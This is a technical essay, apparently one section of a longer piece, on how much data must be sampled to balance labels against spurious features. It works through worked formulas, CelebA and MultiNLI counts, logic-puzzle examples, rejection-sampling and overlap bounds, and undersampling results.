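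Idrissi and colleagues published group counts that can be used to compare the methods. CelebA's training data contain 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 other women and 66,874 other men. Only 2% of the men are blond, so k is about 25 with coverage preserved. The table gives the number of examples each method would keep, with k in brackets. One of the datasets in the table, CivilComments, consists of online comments. Its label is whether a comment is toxic, and the feature is whether the comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. MultiNLI has three labels, and each must make up a third of every cell, so k = 1/(3m) with coverage preserved, where m is the share of the rarest label.

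| Dataset | Original | Coverage may change | Coverage preserved | Cut to smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 162,770 | 48,534 (3.4) | 6,615 (24.6) | 5,548 (29.3) |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 61,030 (4.4) | 42,570 (6.3) | 50,924 (5.3) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 177,057 (1.2) | 64,125 (3.2) | 9,126 (22.6) |

Cutting to the smallest group takes about as many examples as preserving coverage in CelebA, where the numbers of men and women are similar. In MultiNLI it takes seven times as many, because only 7% of the hypotheses contain one of the four negation words and these pairs must make up half of the balanced dataset. In CivilComments it takes slightly fewer examples than preserving coverage, because the smallest group (toxic comments that mention none of the listed groups) belongs to the larger cell, which can shrink.

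Sagawa and colleagues explain why large models may need more than 95% of a dataset thrown away, even though reweighting would keep all of it. A model with enough parameters can fit every training example, if necessary by memorising it. In the linear models they analysed, training then converges to the same classifier with or without the weights. That classifier tends to be the one that requires the least memorising. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the few exceptions, while one that relies on the genuine feature has to memorise every example where that feature is too noisy to give the right answer. Most of these noisy examples are in the large groups, so dropping examples from those groups removes much of the genuine feature's disadvantage.

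A model may not need exactly equal groups. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied a simplified mathematical setting with one genuine and one spurious feature. For each of 117,649 mixes of the four groups, they calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier for that mix on data with four equal groups. The balanced mix gave 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes gave more than 91.8%, and some of these were far from balanced.

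Accepting some imbalance lowers k, but k still grows in proportion to 1/m. If the rarer label has to fill only a share t of each cell, instead of half, the same derivation gives k = t/m. Lowering t from a half to a quarter halves k, but a cell with a minority share of 0.001 would still require a factor of 250.

### Allowing for chance

The formulas give the number of examples needed on average. The number of rare examples in a sample varies by chance, so builders who sample exactly k times the target will fall short in the worst cell about half the time.

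The margin needed depends on how many rare examples the cell requires. For a 99% chance of success when the rarer label is very scarce, a cell that needs 1,000 rare examples requires a sample large enough to contain about 1,075 on average. A cell that needs 100 requires an average of about 125, and one that needs 10 requires about 19. Small cells therefore require somewhat more sampling, even though the frequency cancels out of the formula. The 80-rule cell needs 1,161 unprovable puzzles, so a margin of about 7% would be enough, which raises k from 6.8 to 7.3.

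Sometimes not enough examples exist. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a dataset for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers wanted 4,000 examples of each arithmetic pattern, with every number and result a whole number from 1 to 99. For each pattern, a program drew random numbers until it had enough examples or had made 10 million draws. It fell short on 15 patterns. For A × B × C it found only 315 examples. A count by hand shows that no more exist, because there are only 315 ways, ignoring order, to choose three positive whole numbers whose product is at most 99.

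## Why combined features predict the label more strongly

The balanced puzzles still contained at least two other statistical features, the number of facts and a measure of rule length that Zhang and colleagues call the branching factor. To estimate how hard it would be to remove all three features at once, they calculated how skewed the labels become when a guesser knows one, two or all three features.

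### The number of facts and the branching factor

A fact works like a rule without conditions, so by monotonicity an extra fact can help a proof but never invalidate one. The number of facts also affects the label more directly, because the program picks the query at random from the puzzle's predicates, and the more of them are facts, the more likely the query is to be one.

The branching factor is the average number of predicates per statement:

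branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

The length of a rule is the number of its conditions plus one for its conclusion, so it is between 2 and 4. A fact has length 1. The earlier puzzle about whether Alice is proud has two facts and five rules with lengths 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3, so its branching factor is (2 + 13)/(2 + 5) ≈ 2.1.

A high branching factor makes a proof less likely, because a rule applies only when all its conditions hold. If each condition held 60% of the time, independently of the others, a rule with one condition would apply 60% of the time and a rule with three only 22%. In the Rule-Priority set, the share of provable puzzles falls as the branching factor rises. The researchers found that both features also correlate with the label in Label-Priority and under uniform sampling.

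The three features overlap because the formula for the branching factor includes the numbers of facts and rules. More facts lower the branching factor towards 1, and more rules raise it towards the average rule length, which is about 3.

### One cell and three features

Zhang and colleagues started with the puzzles that have 15 facts, then narrowed that group twice. The odds in the table are the number of provable puzzles for each unprovable one.

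| What the guesser knows | Provable | Odds | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 39 | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | 110 | 55.6 |

The share of unprovable puzzles falls from 9.2% to 0.9% and k rises tenfold, even though the share of provable puzzles only rises from 90.8% to 99.1%. The researchers described this growth in k as roughly exponential and noted that the values of k are only lower bounds, because the labels may be more skewed in other cells.

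### What happens when a feature splits a cell

Adding a feature can never make balancing easier if coverage must be preserved. In the invented set of photographs, 50 show grass and five of those have no cow, so the minority share is 0.10 and k is 5. Suppose 30 of the 50 also show a fence. If three of the five exceptions are among those 30, the minority share is 0.10 in both new cells, and k is still 5. Any other division leaves one cell with a smaller share. For example, if only one of the 30 photographs with a fence lacks a cow, the minority share in that cell is 1/30, and k rises to 15.

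The same reasoning applies to every further feature. When a new feature splits a cell, the cell's minority share is an average of the shares in the pieces, so at least one piece must be at least as skewed as the whole cell. How quickly k rises depends on how the features relate to one another.

### Why the odds multiply

The effect of combining features is easiest to see in terms of odds. If the commoner label makes up 90% of a cell, the odds in its favour are 0.9/0.1 = 9. The formula k = 1/(2m) then becomes

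k = (1 + odds)/2,

because 1/m is equal to 1 plus the odds. For odds of 39 this gives 20, as in the table.

Suppose the features are independent given the label, meaning that among examples with the same label, knowing one feature does not help to predict another. Observing a feature's value then multiplies the odds of a label by the probability of that value among examples with the label, divided by its probability among examples with the other label. If grass appears in 60% of the photographs with a cow and 20% of those without, seeing grass multiplies the odds of a cow by 3. If seeing a fence multiplies the odds by 2, seeing both multiplies them by 6.

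Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, traces this idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and credits the statistician I. J. Good with bringing it into statistical practice. Good called the change in the log-odds the weight of evidence. The total weight of two pieces of evidence is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second once the first is known (*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, 2019). If the two pieces are independent given the label, the second has the same weight whether or not the first is known.

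Independent features of similar strength add roughly equal amounts to the log-odds when they all point to the same label. The odds and k therefore grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Features that match the label 70% of the time

Consider a dataset in which the two labels are equally common and each of d features has two values, "points to true" and "points to false". Each feature matches the label 70% of the time, and the features are independent given the label. No single feature predicts the label very well, and balancing one requires a k of only 1.7.

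The most skewed cells are those in which all the features agree. Each feature multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, so in these cells

k = (1 + (7/3)^d)/2.

The table also gives the cost when coverage may change, which follows from a different calculation.

| Number of features d | Commoner label when all agree | k, coverage preserved | k, coverage may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
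| 3 | 92.7% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 35 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 99.98% | about 2,400 | 5.1 |
| 11 | 99.99% | about 5,600 | 6.4 |

Three of these weak features together predict the label as well as a count of 80 rules does in the logic puzzles. With ten features, a dataset of 560,000 examples would contain about 7,900 in which every feature points to "true". On average, fewer than two of these would have the label "false", but a balanced dataset with the same coverage needs about 3,950 such examples. The builders would have to sample about 1.3 billion examples to find that many.

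### The same features without the coverage requirement

If coverage may change, k = 1/(2e), where e is the error rate of the best guess from the features. When the features are equally reliable, the best guess is a majority vote. With three features that are each wrong 30% of the time, the vote is wrong if at least two of them are wrong, so e = 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216 and k ≈ 2.3. With eleven such features, e ≈ 0.078 and k ≈ 6.4. An even number of features does no better than the odd number below it, because the vote can tie.

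Growth is still exponential, but much slower. The error rate adds up, over all cells, the smaller of the two labels' probabilities, and the smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) uses a more general version of this inequality to bound the error of the best possible classifier. Applied to the example, it works as follows:

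1. For one feature, multiply the probabilities of each value under the two labels, take the square root, and add the results: √(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.917.
2. For d independent features, the corresponding sum is 0.917^d.
3. Each label has a probability of one half, so e is at most half of that sum.
4. Therefore k = 1/(2e) is at least (1/0.917)^d, or about 1.09^d.

Each added feature thus multiplies k by about 1.09 in the long run, compared with 2.33 when coverage must be preserved. Growth is somewhat faster at first because, in the refined formula that *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) gives for problems of this kind, the error also shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, which here are the features. Between one feature and eleven, k grows by an average of 14% per feature. It passes 100 at 39 features, compared with seven when coverage must be preserved.

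As with a single feature, the saving comes from nearly emptying the most skewed cells. With eleven features, all of them agree in about one in 51 examples before balancing and one in 44,000 after. The share of examples in which the features split six to five rises from 19% to 72%.

### Features that repeat one another

Real features are rarely independent given the label, and adding one that repeats information in the others makes the set only slightly harder to remove. For example, adding an exact copy of a feature leaves every cell unchanged, so k stays the same.

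Partial repetition can also stop the growth. Suppose a hidden property, such as whether a photograph comes from a farm, matches the label 90% of the time. Each visible feature matches the hidden property 75% of the time and has no other connection with the label. Each feature then matches the label 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, as before. But even knowing the hidden property would give odds of only 9, so k can never exceed 5. With coverage preserved, one, three, five and ten features of this kind give k of 1.7, 3.9, 4.8 and 5.0, compared with 1.7, 6.9, 35 and 2,400 for the independent features.

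Telling these two situations apart requires measuring how much each feature adds to the prediction of the label once the others are known, not just how well it predicts the label on its own.

Statisticians who study cause and effect face the same problem. To compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not, they need treated and untreated people in every group. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, explains that the more characteristics they use to define "similar", the better those characteristics predict who was treated. The treatment corresponds to the label, and the characteristics correspond to the features.

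In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) measured the total difference between the treated and untreated groups as a sum with one term per characteristic. Each term counts only the information that its characteristic adds to the earlier ones, so the sum can level off if later characteristics mostly repeat earlier ones. The researchers treat highly correlated characteristics as the main exception to their pessimistic results, and the hidden farm is an example.

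*Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) split the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into components such as coarse and fine detail. Much of the information about what a picture shows was present in more than one component, and little was unique to any of them. This suggests that the cost of balancing image features may grow more slowly than the independent example implies. However, the study covered everything in the pictures that predicts the label, and spurious features may behave differently. It also found a large amount of information that appears only when components are combined, which makes the cost grow faster.

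### Features that are informative only together

A combination of features can predict the label even when none of them does so alone. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) gives the standard example, the XOR function, in which the label is "true" when exactly one of two features is present. If all four combinations are equally common, each feature alone leaves the odds even, so k is 1 and no balancing is needed. Together the two features determine the label, so k is infinite and no amount of sampling can balance the labels within each combination.

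The example is artificial, but less extreme versions can occur in real data, so checking each feature separately does not show that their combinations are harmless.

In *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) propose measuring such effects by separating the information that two sets of features give about the label into what both sets provide, what only one set provides, and what only the combination provides. Their measure of a dataset's spuriousness is the information that the spurious features provide and the genuine ones do not, and they prove that adding spurious features never reduces it.

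This measure would miss the problem with the logic puzzles, though. The facts and rules fully determine the label, so the number of rules adds no information beyond them and the measured spuriousness is zero. BERT relied on the number of rules anyway, perhaps because counting is easier to learn than forward chaining. The amount of data needed for balancing depends only on how well the spurious features predict the label, not on the genuine features.

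### How well the puzzles support exponential growth

The argument from independent features shows that exponential growth is possible. The evidence that it happens in the puzzles is three values of k, all from one cell and the larger cells that contain it. From the first value to the second, k rises by a factor of 3.6, and from the second to the third by 2.8. If the labels were equally common before the guesser knew anything, k would start at 1 and rise by a factor of 5.5 to the first value. These factors fall each time, whereas steady exponential growth would keep them equal. There are too few points to tell whether the factors would settle above 1 or keep falling until k levelled off, as it does with the hidden farm.

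The order of the features also affects their factors, because each factor measures only what its feature adds to the earlier ones. The number of rules was added last, after the branching factor, which already carries much of the same information. In a puzzle with 15 facts and rules of average length, a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 corresponds to between 71 and 105 rules, and puzzles with that many rules are usually provable. This probably explains why adding the branching factor raised the share of provable puzzles, even though a higher branching factor goes with fewer provable puzzles across the whole dataset.

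A puzzle with only 58 rules falls within that range if its rules are slightly longer than average. Given how the program draws its numbers, roughly 40 puzzles in a set of 560,000 should meet all three conditions. (The same calculation gives about 2,400 puzzles with 80 rules, close to the actual 2,322.) One unprovable puzzle among 40 would be 2.5%, so the reported 0.9% probably comes from a larger sample. But even 5.6 million puzzles would contain only about 400 in this cell, three or four of them unprovable. With such small numbers, the true k for the cell could easily be half or twice the reported 55.6.

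Small cells also need a larger margin to allow for chance. To fill half of the 40 places, the builders need 20 unprovable puzzles. For a 99% chance of finding that many, they need a sample large enough to contain about 32 on average, which raises k from 55.6 to almost 90.

Zhang and colleagues could have picked a cell that suited their argument, and another cell might have given different factors and so a different rate of growth. The choice of cell affects the lower bound much less, because when coverage must be preserved, a single badly skewed cell is enough to make the spurious features hard to remove from the whole dataset.

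### Expensive or impossible

The figures in the researchers' table are not enough to establish their conclusion that removing several statistical features jointly is computationally infeasible. A factor of 55.6 means sampling about 31 million puzzles, which would take about 110 hours at the speed they reported for their 40-core processor. That is a long time for a small experiment, but a university laboratory could easily run it. It is also less than the 200 hours they estimated for balancing only the number of rules in puzzles with up to 110 rules.

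That comparison shows how far the table understates the cost. Adding features never lowers k, so balancing all three features over the same puzzles must also take a factor of more than 100. The most skewed combinations probably require far more, but a normal-sized dataset is too small to measure their minority shares. There are 3,600 combinations of the number of facts and the number of rules, so a set of 560,000 puzzles has on average about 156 for each, before the branching factor divides them further. Many of the resulting cells would contain no unprovable puzzles, and the builders could not tell whether such puzzles are rare or do not exist.

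Some cells cannot contain puzzles with both labels. A puzzle has at most 30 predicates, so if it has 30 facts, every predicate is a fact and the query must be provable. Builders therefore cannot balance the labels for every number of facts, even if they consider no other feature. This is a minor obstacle because they can leave out the few puzzles with 30 facts. Inferring the label "true" from 30 facts is also not misleading, since it is correct in every puzzle.

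The features missing from the table are a stronger reason to think that removing several features at once is infeasible. Zhang and colleagues argue that there are countless statistical features, some too complicated for a person to think of, and that any of them can combine with others. An obvious candidate is Vompa and Tammet's count of the rules that have the query as their conclusion, which predicted the label better than the total number of rules did.

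If five more features each multiplied k by 2.8, k would reach about 9,000. The builders would then need about five billion puzzles, which would take the same processor about two years. A hundred processors could do it in eight days, but adding another five features would raise that to more than three years. If the later features mostly repeated the earlier ones, the builders would need far fewer puzzles.

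## Lower bounds on the cost, and what they assume

The values of k that Zhang and colleagues calculated are lower bounds based on a single cell. Statistical theory gives more general bounds, each of which holds only under certain conditions. Some limit what anyone can achieve by selecting examples from a fixed source, and others limit how many informative features a dataset can have before k becomes large.

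### The floor set by one cell

A single cell gives a lower bound of 1/(2m) on k. This bound assumes that the dataset's builders take every example from the same source, balance every cell exactly and preserve coverage.

Larger cells give a weaker but more reliable lower bound, because they allow a better estimate of m. The cell of all puzzles with 15 facts contains thousands of puzzles, so its k of 5.5 is well measured. This value is also a valid lower bound for joint balancing. The value of 55.6 for all three features is much less certain.

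### Selecting from a fixed source

Balancing by dropping examples is a case of rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951 and which turns random draws from a source distribution into draws from a target distribution. Each kind of example has a ratio, its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source, and M is the largest of these ratios. The sampler keeps each draw with a probability equal to its ratio divided by M. The remaining examples follow the target distribution exactly, and on average the sampler keeps one draw in M.

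For the 100 photographs of cows and grass, the target gives each of the four groups a probability of 0.25:

| Group | Source | Target | Ratio | Chance of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, cow | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Grass, no cow | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 1 |
| No grass, cow | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| No grass, no cow | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

The largest ratio is 5, so the method keeps one photograph in five, or 20 of the 100. In general, the rarer label of a cell with frequency q has probability qm in the source and q/2 in the target. The ratio of target to source is 1/(2m), so M equals k.

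No other way of selecting examples would need fewer draws, as Block and Polyanskiy (2023) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*. Suppose someone draws n examples and picks one by any rule. The chance of picking a photograph of grass without a cow is at most the chance that at least one of the n draws is such a photograph, which is at most n × 0.05. Raising that chance to 0.25 therefore takes at least five draws. The same argument works for every source and target.

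### Accepting a dataset that is almost balanced

The rest of Block and Polyanskiy's paper covers approximate sampling, where the result may differ slightly from the target. They measure the tolerated error, ε, in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

In a balancing problem, with k draws per finished example, the rarer label can fill a share km of its cell. If km is below one half, the cell falls short by 1/2 − km. The smallest possible error ε is the sum of these shortfalls, each weighted by its cell's frequency. It is also the amount by which the best guesser can beat a coin toss when predicting labels in the finished dataset from the spurious features. If ε is 5%, that guesser is right 55% of the time.

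Even a small tolerance can greatly reduce the amount of data that must be discarded. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of ten independent features that each match the label 70% of the time, with coverage preserved.

| Tolerated error | Best guesser's accuracy | k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 2,400 |
| 1% | 51% | about 700 |
| 5% | 55% | about 170 |
| 10% | 60% | about 58 |

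Zhang and colleagues made this trade when they stopped balancing at 80 rules, which probably left an error of 4% to 5%.

Tolerating some error slows the exponential growth but does not stop it. With an error of 5%, k must be about 15 for five of the 70% features and 170 for ten. In a typical example, seven of every ten features point to the right label and three to the wrong one, which leaves the net evidence of four features. The odds in a typical cell are therefore (7/3)^(0.4d), which grows by a factor of 1.40 per feature. With a fixed tolerance, k grows by the same factor in the long run, compared with 2.33 for exact balancing.

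### What a divergence can and cannot show

The calculation above needs the minority share of every cell. Block and Polyanskiy study what follows when only the divergence between source and target is known, which is a single number for how far apart the two distributions are. Each divergence they consider is an average, over the source distribution, of a convex function of the ratio of target to source probability. The function is zero when the ratio is 1. For the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, it is the squared difference between the ratio and 1.

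If this divergence is D, about D/ε draws are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives much less weight to large ratios, the number of draws can be as high as e^(D/ε). Some divergences, including the total variation distance itself, give no guarantee, because they can be small even when the target contains examples that never occur in the source, such as puzzles with 30 facts and the label "false".

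Block and Polyanskiy also prove nearly matching lower bounds, but these say that for a given divergence there exist a source and a target that need this many draws. Other pairs with the same divergence may need far fewer. Two invented datasets show how large the difference can be:

- In dataset A, 4% of the examples lie in a cell where one label in 4,000 is the rarer one. All other cells are already balanced.
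- In dataset B, the rarer label makes up 0.61% of every cell.

The χ² divergence between the original and the balanced version is about 40 for both datasets. With a tolerated error of 1%, dataset A needs 1,000 draws per finished example and dataset B only 80. Dataset A has the structure that Block and Polyanskiy use in their proof. Its difficult examples are extremely rare in the source but make up slightly too much of the target to ignore. They prove that such datasets can exist, but not that the logic puzzles are one of them.

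A later result, from *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (Block and Shetty, 2026), depends more directly on the ratios. It uses a threshold M such that examples with a ratio of M or more make up at most a share ε of the target. The number of draws needed is then about M, up to logarithmic factors. In dataset A, 2% of the target has a ratio of 2,000, so a tolerance of 1% requires a threshold of about 2,000. In dataset B, no ratio is above 82. Builders who can estimate the distribution of the ratios should use it rather than any single divergence.

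### A limit on how much the features can reveal

A theorem that D'Amour and colleagues proved for causal inference shows how k must change as the number of features grows, which none of the results above do. It concerns strict overlap, a condition that many methods for comparing treated and untreated people require. Strict overlap means that for every combination of characteristics, the probability of treatment lies between some fixed η and 1 − η. In terms of labels and spurious features, it means that every cell has a minority share of at least η.

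The theorem limits the KL divergence between the feature values of examples labeled "true" and those of examples labeled "false". This divergence is the average weight of evidence for "true" that the features provide, over all examples with that label. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the two labels are equally common, strict overlap implies that

KL divergence ≤ (1 − 2η) × ln((1 − η)/η).

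The right-hand side does not depend on the number of features. It equals the divergence when every cell is as skewed as η allows. In that case, a share 1 − η of the "true" examples lies in cells that favour "true", where the weight of evidence is ln((1 − η)/η). The remaining share η lies in cells that favour "false", where the weight is −ln((1 − η)/η). The average weight is therefore (1 − 2η) ln((1 − η)/η), and less skewed cells can only lower it.

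If the features keep adding new information, however, the divergence eventually exceeds the limit and strict overlap fails.

A lower bound on k follows from D'Amour and colleagues' theorem, although they do not discuss dataset balancing. Suppose the labels are equally common and d features add δ nats each, on average.

1. The KL divergence is then dδ.
2. With coverage preserved, k = 1/(2η), where η is the smallest minority share in any cell. So η = 1/(2k).
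3. Substituting this gives dδ ≤ (1 − 1/k) × ln(2k − 1).
4. The factor 1 − 1/k is less than 1, so dδ ≤ ln(2k − 1).
5. Therefore k ≥ (1 + e^(dδ))/2.

The cost of exact joint balancing therefore grows at least exponentially with the number of features, as long as the average new information per feature does not shrink. Unlike the calculation with independent features, this derivation allows the features to depend on one another in any way.

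By the inequality in step 3, the features can carry at most 2.65 nats in total if the sampling factor is 10, 5.24 if it is 100, and 7.59 if it is 1,000. A feature that matches the label 70% of the time carries 0.4 × ln(7/3) = 0.34 nats, so these limits allow at most 7, 15 and 22 independent features of this kind. Each tenfold increase in sampling therefore allows seven or eight more.

### How loose the bound is

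For the 70% features, the bound is valid but far below the true cost. The table compares it with the exact values of k and with a second bound, which follows from the same paper. D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap limits the χ² divergence to 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4 when the labels are equally common. If the features are independent, each additional 70% feature multiplies 1 plus this divergence by 1.76.

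| Number of features | Bound from KL | Bound from χ² | Exact k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 35 |
| 10 | 15 | 145 | about 2,400 |

The KL bound is loose because the divergence is an average over examples, whereas k depends on the most skewed cell. The bound grows by a factor of 1.40 per feature, the same rate as the odds in a typical cell. The χ² divergence gives a tighter bound because it puts more weight on extreme cells, but it has no equally simple rule for adding up dependent features.

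The bound can't yet be calculated for the logic puzzles, because Zhang and colleagues report how skewed a few cells are but not how many nats each feature adds across the whole dataset. Measuring this would give better evidence for exponential growth than three values of k from nested cells.

A rougher lower bound on k doesn't require cell counts, so it works even when the features have too many combinations to list. D'Amour and colleagues point out that under strict overlap, no classifier that uses only the features can have an accuracy above 1 − η. Builders can therefore train a classifier on the spurious features alone and test it on new examples. If there are two labels and the classifier's accuracy is a, then k is at least 1/(2(1 − a)). For example, if the accuracy is 95%, k is at least 10.

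The same accuracy limits how much builders can gain from trimming, the term in causal inference for leaving out the skewed cells. At most (1 − a)/η of the examples can lie in cells with a minority share of at least η, where a is now the accuracy of the best possible classifier. If a is 99%, at most a tenth of the examples lie in cells with a minority share of 10% or more. To bring k down to 5 by trimming, the builders would have to discard at least 90% of the data.

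### When many features are harmless

In the earlier example of the hidden farm, the hidden property matches the label 90% of the time and carries 0.8 × ln 9 = 1.76 nats, so the visible features together can carry at most that much. The first visible feature contributes 0.34 nats, which leaves at most 1.42 for all the others, however many there are. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a general case in which overlap in the hidden variable guarantees overlap in everything that depends on it. Another general case is a sparse model, where a few features contain all the information about the label and the rest are irrelevant once those few are known.

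Their exemption for highly correlated features comes from a different version of the theorem, which concerns averages. Under strict overlap, the difference between a feature's mean in "true" and "false" examples, averaged over all features, must shrink towards zero as features are added, unless the features are so strongly correlated that most of their variation follows a few common patterns. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls this near-balance a strong requirement for observational studies with many characteristics.

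High correlation makes overlap possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose two measurements of a photograph's brightness are almost identical, but the second is slightly higher whenever the photograph shows a cow. The measurements are highly correlated and each reveals little about the label by itself, but their difference determines the label, so k is infinite.

Even one feature can rule out strict overlap if its values are unbounded. If a measurement follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for each label and the two distributions differ at all, the odds of one label over the other become arbitrarily large at extreme values. Exact balancing is then impossible, so dataset builders have to cut off the extremes or group them with less extreme values. Researchers who compare treated and untreated people often assume strict overlap. *Causal Inference with High-dimensional Discrete Covariates*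 (2024) does this too, but notes that the assumption can restrict the data when there are many characteristics.

### Learning from few exceptions

The bounds so far concern the resources needed to build a balanced dataset. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) shows that, in the worst case, keeping the unbalanced data and using a better training method does not avoid this requirement, because the number of rare examples limits every method.

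In this setting, the training data consist of a large majority group and a small minority group, and the method is given each example's group. The test data contain equal numbers of both. A method is judged by its excess risk, the difference between its error rate and that of the best possible classifier. The minimax excess risk is the lowest worst-case excess risk that any method can achieve, where the worst case is the distribution on which that method does worst.

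They first consider label shift, where one of two labels is rarer in training than in testing. Each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and for each label the density of the inputs changes only gradually along that interval. With n_min examples of the rarer label, the minimax excess risk is at least

1/(600 × n_min^(1/3)).

The lower bound does not depend on the number of majority examples. Unlimited majority data would reveal exactly where the common label occurs, but a method would still have to estimate where the rare label is more likely. Undersampling, which drops majority examples until the groups are equal in size, achieves the same rate when followed by a majority vote within small intervals. In this sense, no method can improve on undersampling by more than a constant factor.

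The cube root matters more than the constant. With 1,000 minority examples, the formula guarantees an excess error of at least 0.017 percentage points, which is negligible. But if the excess error shrinks at this cube-root rate, halving it takes eight times as many minority examples.

Spurious features are closer to the paper's other case, which it calls group-covariate shift. Here the groups differ in their inputs, but the probability of each label given the input is the same in both and changes gradually. One group might be the photographs that follow the grass pattern, and the other the exceptions. The bound now depends on the overlap τ between the inputs of the two groups, which is 1 if they have the same distribution and 0 if they have no inputs in common. (This differs from strict overlap, which concerns the labels within a cell.) The minimax excess risk is at least

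1/(200 × (n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ)^(1/3)),

where n_maj is the number of majority examples. The expression inside the cube root works like an effective sample size. With 1,000 minority and 99,000 majority examples, it is 2,000 for τ = 0, about 3,000 for τ = 0.01 and 51,000 for τ = 0.5. Majority examples help only if τ is large compared with the ratio of minority to majority examples, here about 0.01. When they do help, undersampling is no longer guaranteed to be the best choice, because it throws them away.

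Photographs that follow the grass pattern and photographs that break it have little or no overlap, as the worst case assumes. But the worst case also assumes that the correct labels in one region of inputs give no information about those in a distant region, and real tasks have more structure than that. A cow on a beach looks much like a cow on grass, and forward chaining solves a puzzle with 80 rules in the same way whether or not the query is provable. A model that picks up this structure can learn about the exceptions from the majority. Chatterji and colleagues similarly argue that a method must use the specific structure of the shift to beat undersampling.

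The prediction was also tested on real pictures, with convolutional networks that distinguish cats from dogs. The initial dataset had 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, of which 80% were used for training. The test set had equal numbers of both. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original ratio was less than 2 points better than adding only dogs. The networks used a weighted loss, so reweighting had not made up for the missing dogs. This is a small experiment on label imbalance, without a known spurious feature.

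Chatterji and colleagues also compiled results from other researchers, which are more mixed. Undersampling's accuracy on the worst-served group was within 1.3 points of the best alternative's on CelebA and CivilComments, and higher on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI it was 68.9%, against 78.0% for the best alternative. Undersampling keeps only about 4% of MultiNLI's training pairs, and the gap suggests that the discarded pairs contained useful information about the rare ones.

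### A source that can change

All the bounds on k assume a fixed source of examples. Rejection sampling can only select from what the source supplies, and the minority shares in the overlap theorem are properties of that source. At 80 rules, the Rule-Priority program generates about 14 puzzles for every unprovable one. A designer who could write unprovable puzzles directly would need only one attempt for each, and the bounds on k would no longer apply. The bound of Chatterji and colleagues would still determine how many rare examples a method needs in the worst case, but it doesn't measure the work of producing them.

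## Balancing single features, pairs and all combinations

A designer who can write the missing examples directly still has to decide which combinations of features need them. Balancing each feature separately adds only one condition per feature. Suppose half of all photographs show a cow. If half of the photographs with grass show a cow, then half of those without grass must too, so balancing grass adds one condition, and balancing fences adds another.

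Joint balancing imposes one condition per cell, so grass and fences require four conditions and d two-valued features require 2^d. Builders can also balance every single feature and every pair but no larger combinations. The table lists the number of conditions for each choice, counting the overall balance of the labels as one condition.

| Features | Each feature | Each feature and pair | Every combination |
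|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

Fewer conditions usually mean a smaller oversampling factor, k. In the earlier example, ten independent features each match the label 70% of the time. On average, seven of the ten match, and separate balancing has to reduce this to five. The method that discards the least data keeps every example with five or fewer matching features and some of those with six. This retains 21% of the data, so k is about 4.8. For joint balancing, k is about 5.1 if coverage may change and about 2,400 if it may not.

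### Competency problems

Language researchers disagree about how much of this balancing a dataset needs. Gardner and colleagues hold that complex language-understanding tasks should be competency problems, which they define as tasks where no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, Pr(label | feature) must then be 0.5 for every feature. They mostly treat individual words as the features.

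Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. Reviews that contain it are mostly positive, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and judges the review as a whole. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model understands how people express sentiment has to remove the correlation, because it mainly reflects how often reviewers use the word in praise.

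To explain why real datasets fall short of the standard, they use a simple model of biased collection. A person draws an example from a source in which the word is uninformative. If the word appears with the "wrong" label, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws again. Among the examples with the word, all those with the favoured label survive, but only a share 1 − r of the others. The conditional label probability is therefore

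(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

This gives 0.5 for r = 0, 0.67 for r = 0.5 and 0.91 for r = 0.9. The minority share is (1 − r)/(2 − r), so undoing the bias while preserving coverage requires k = 1.5 for r = 0.5 and k = 5.5 for r = 0.9.

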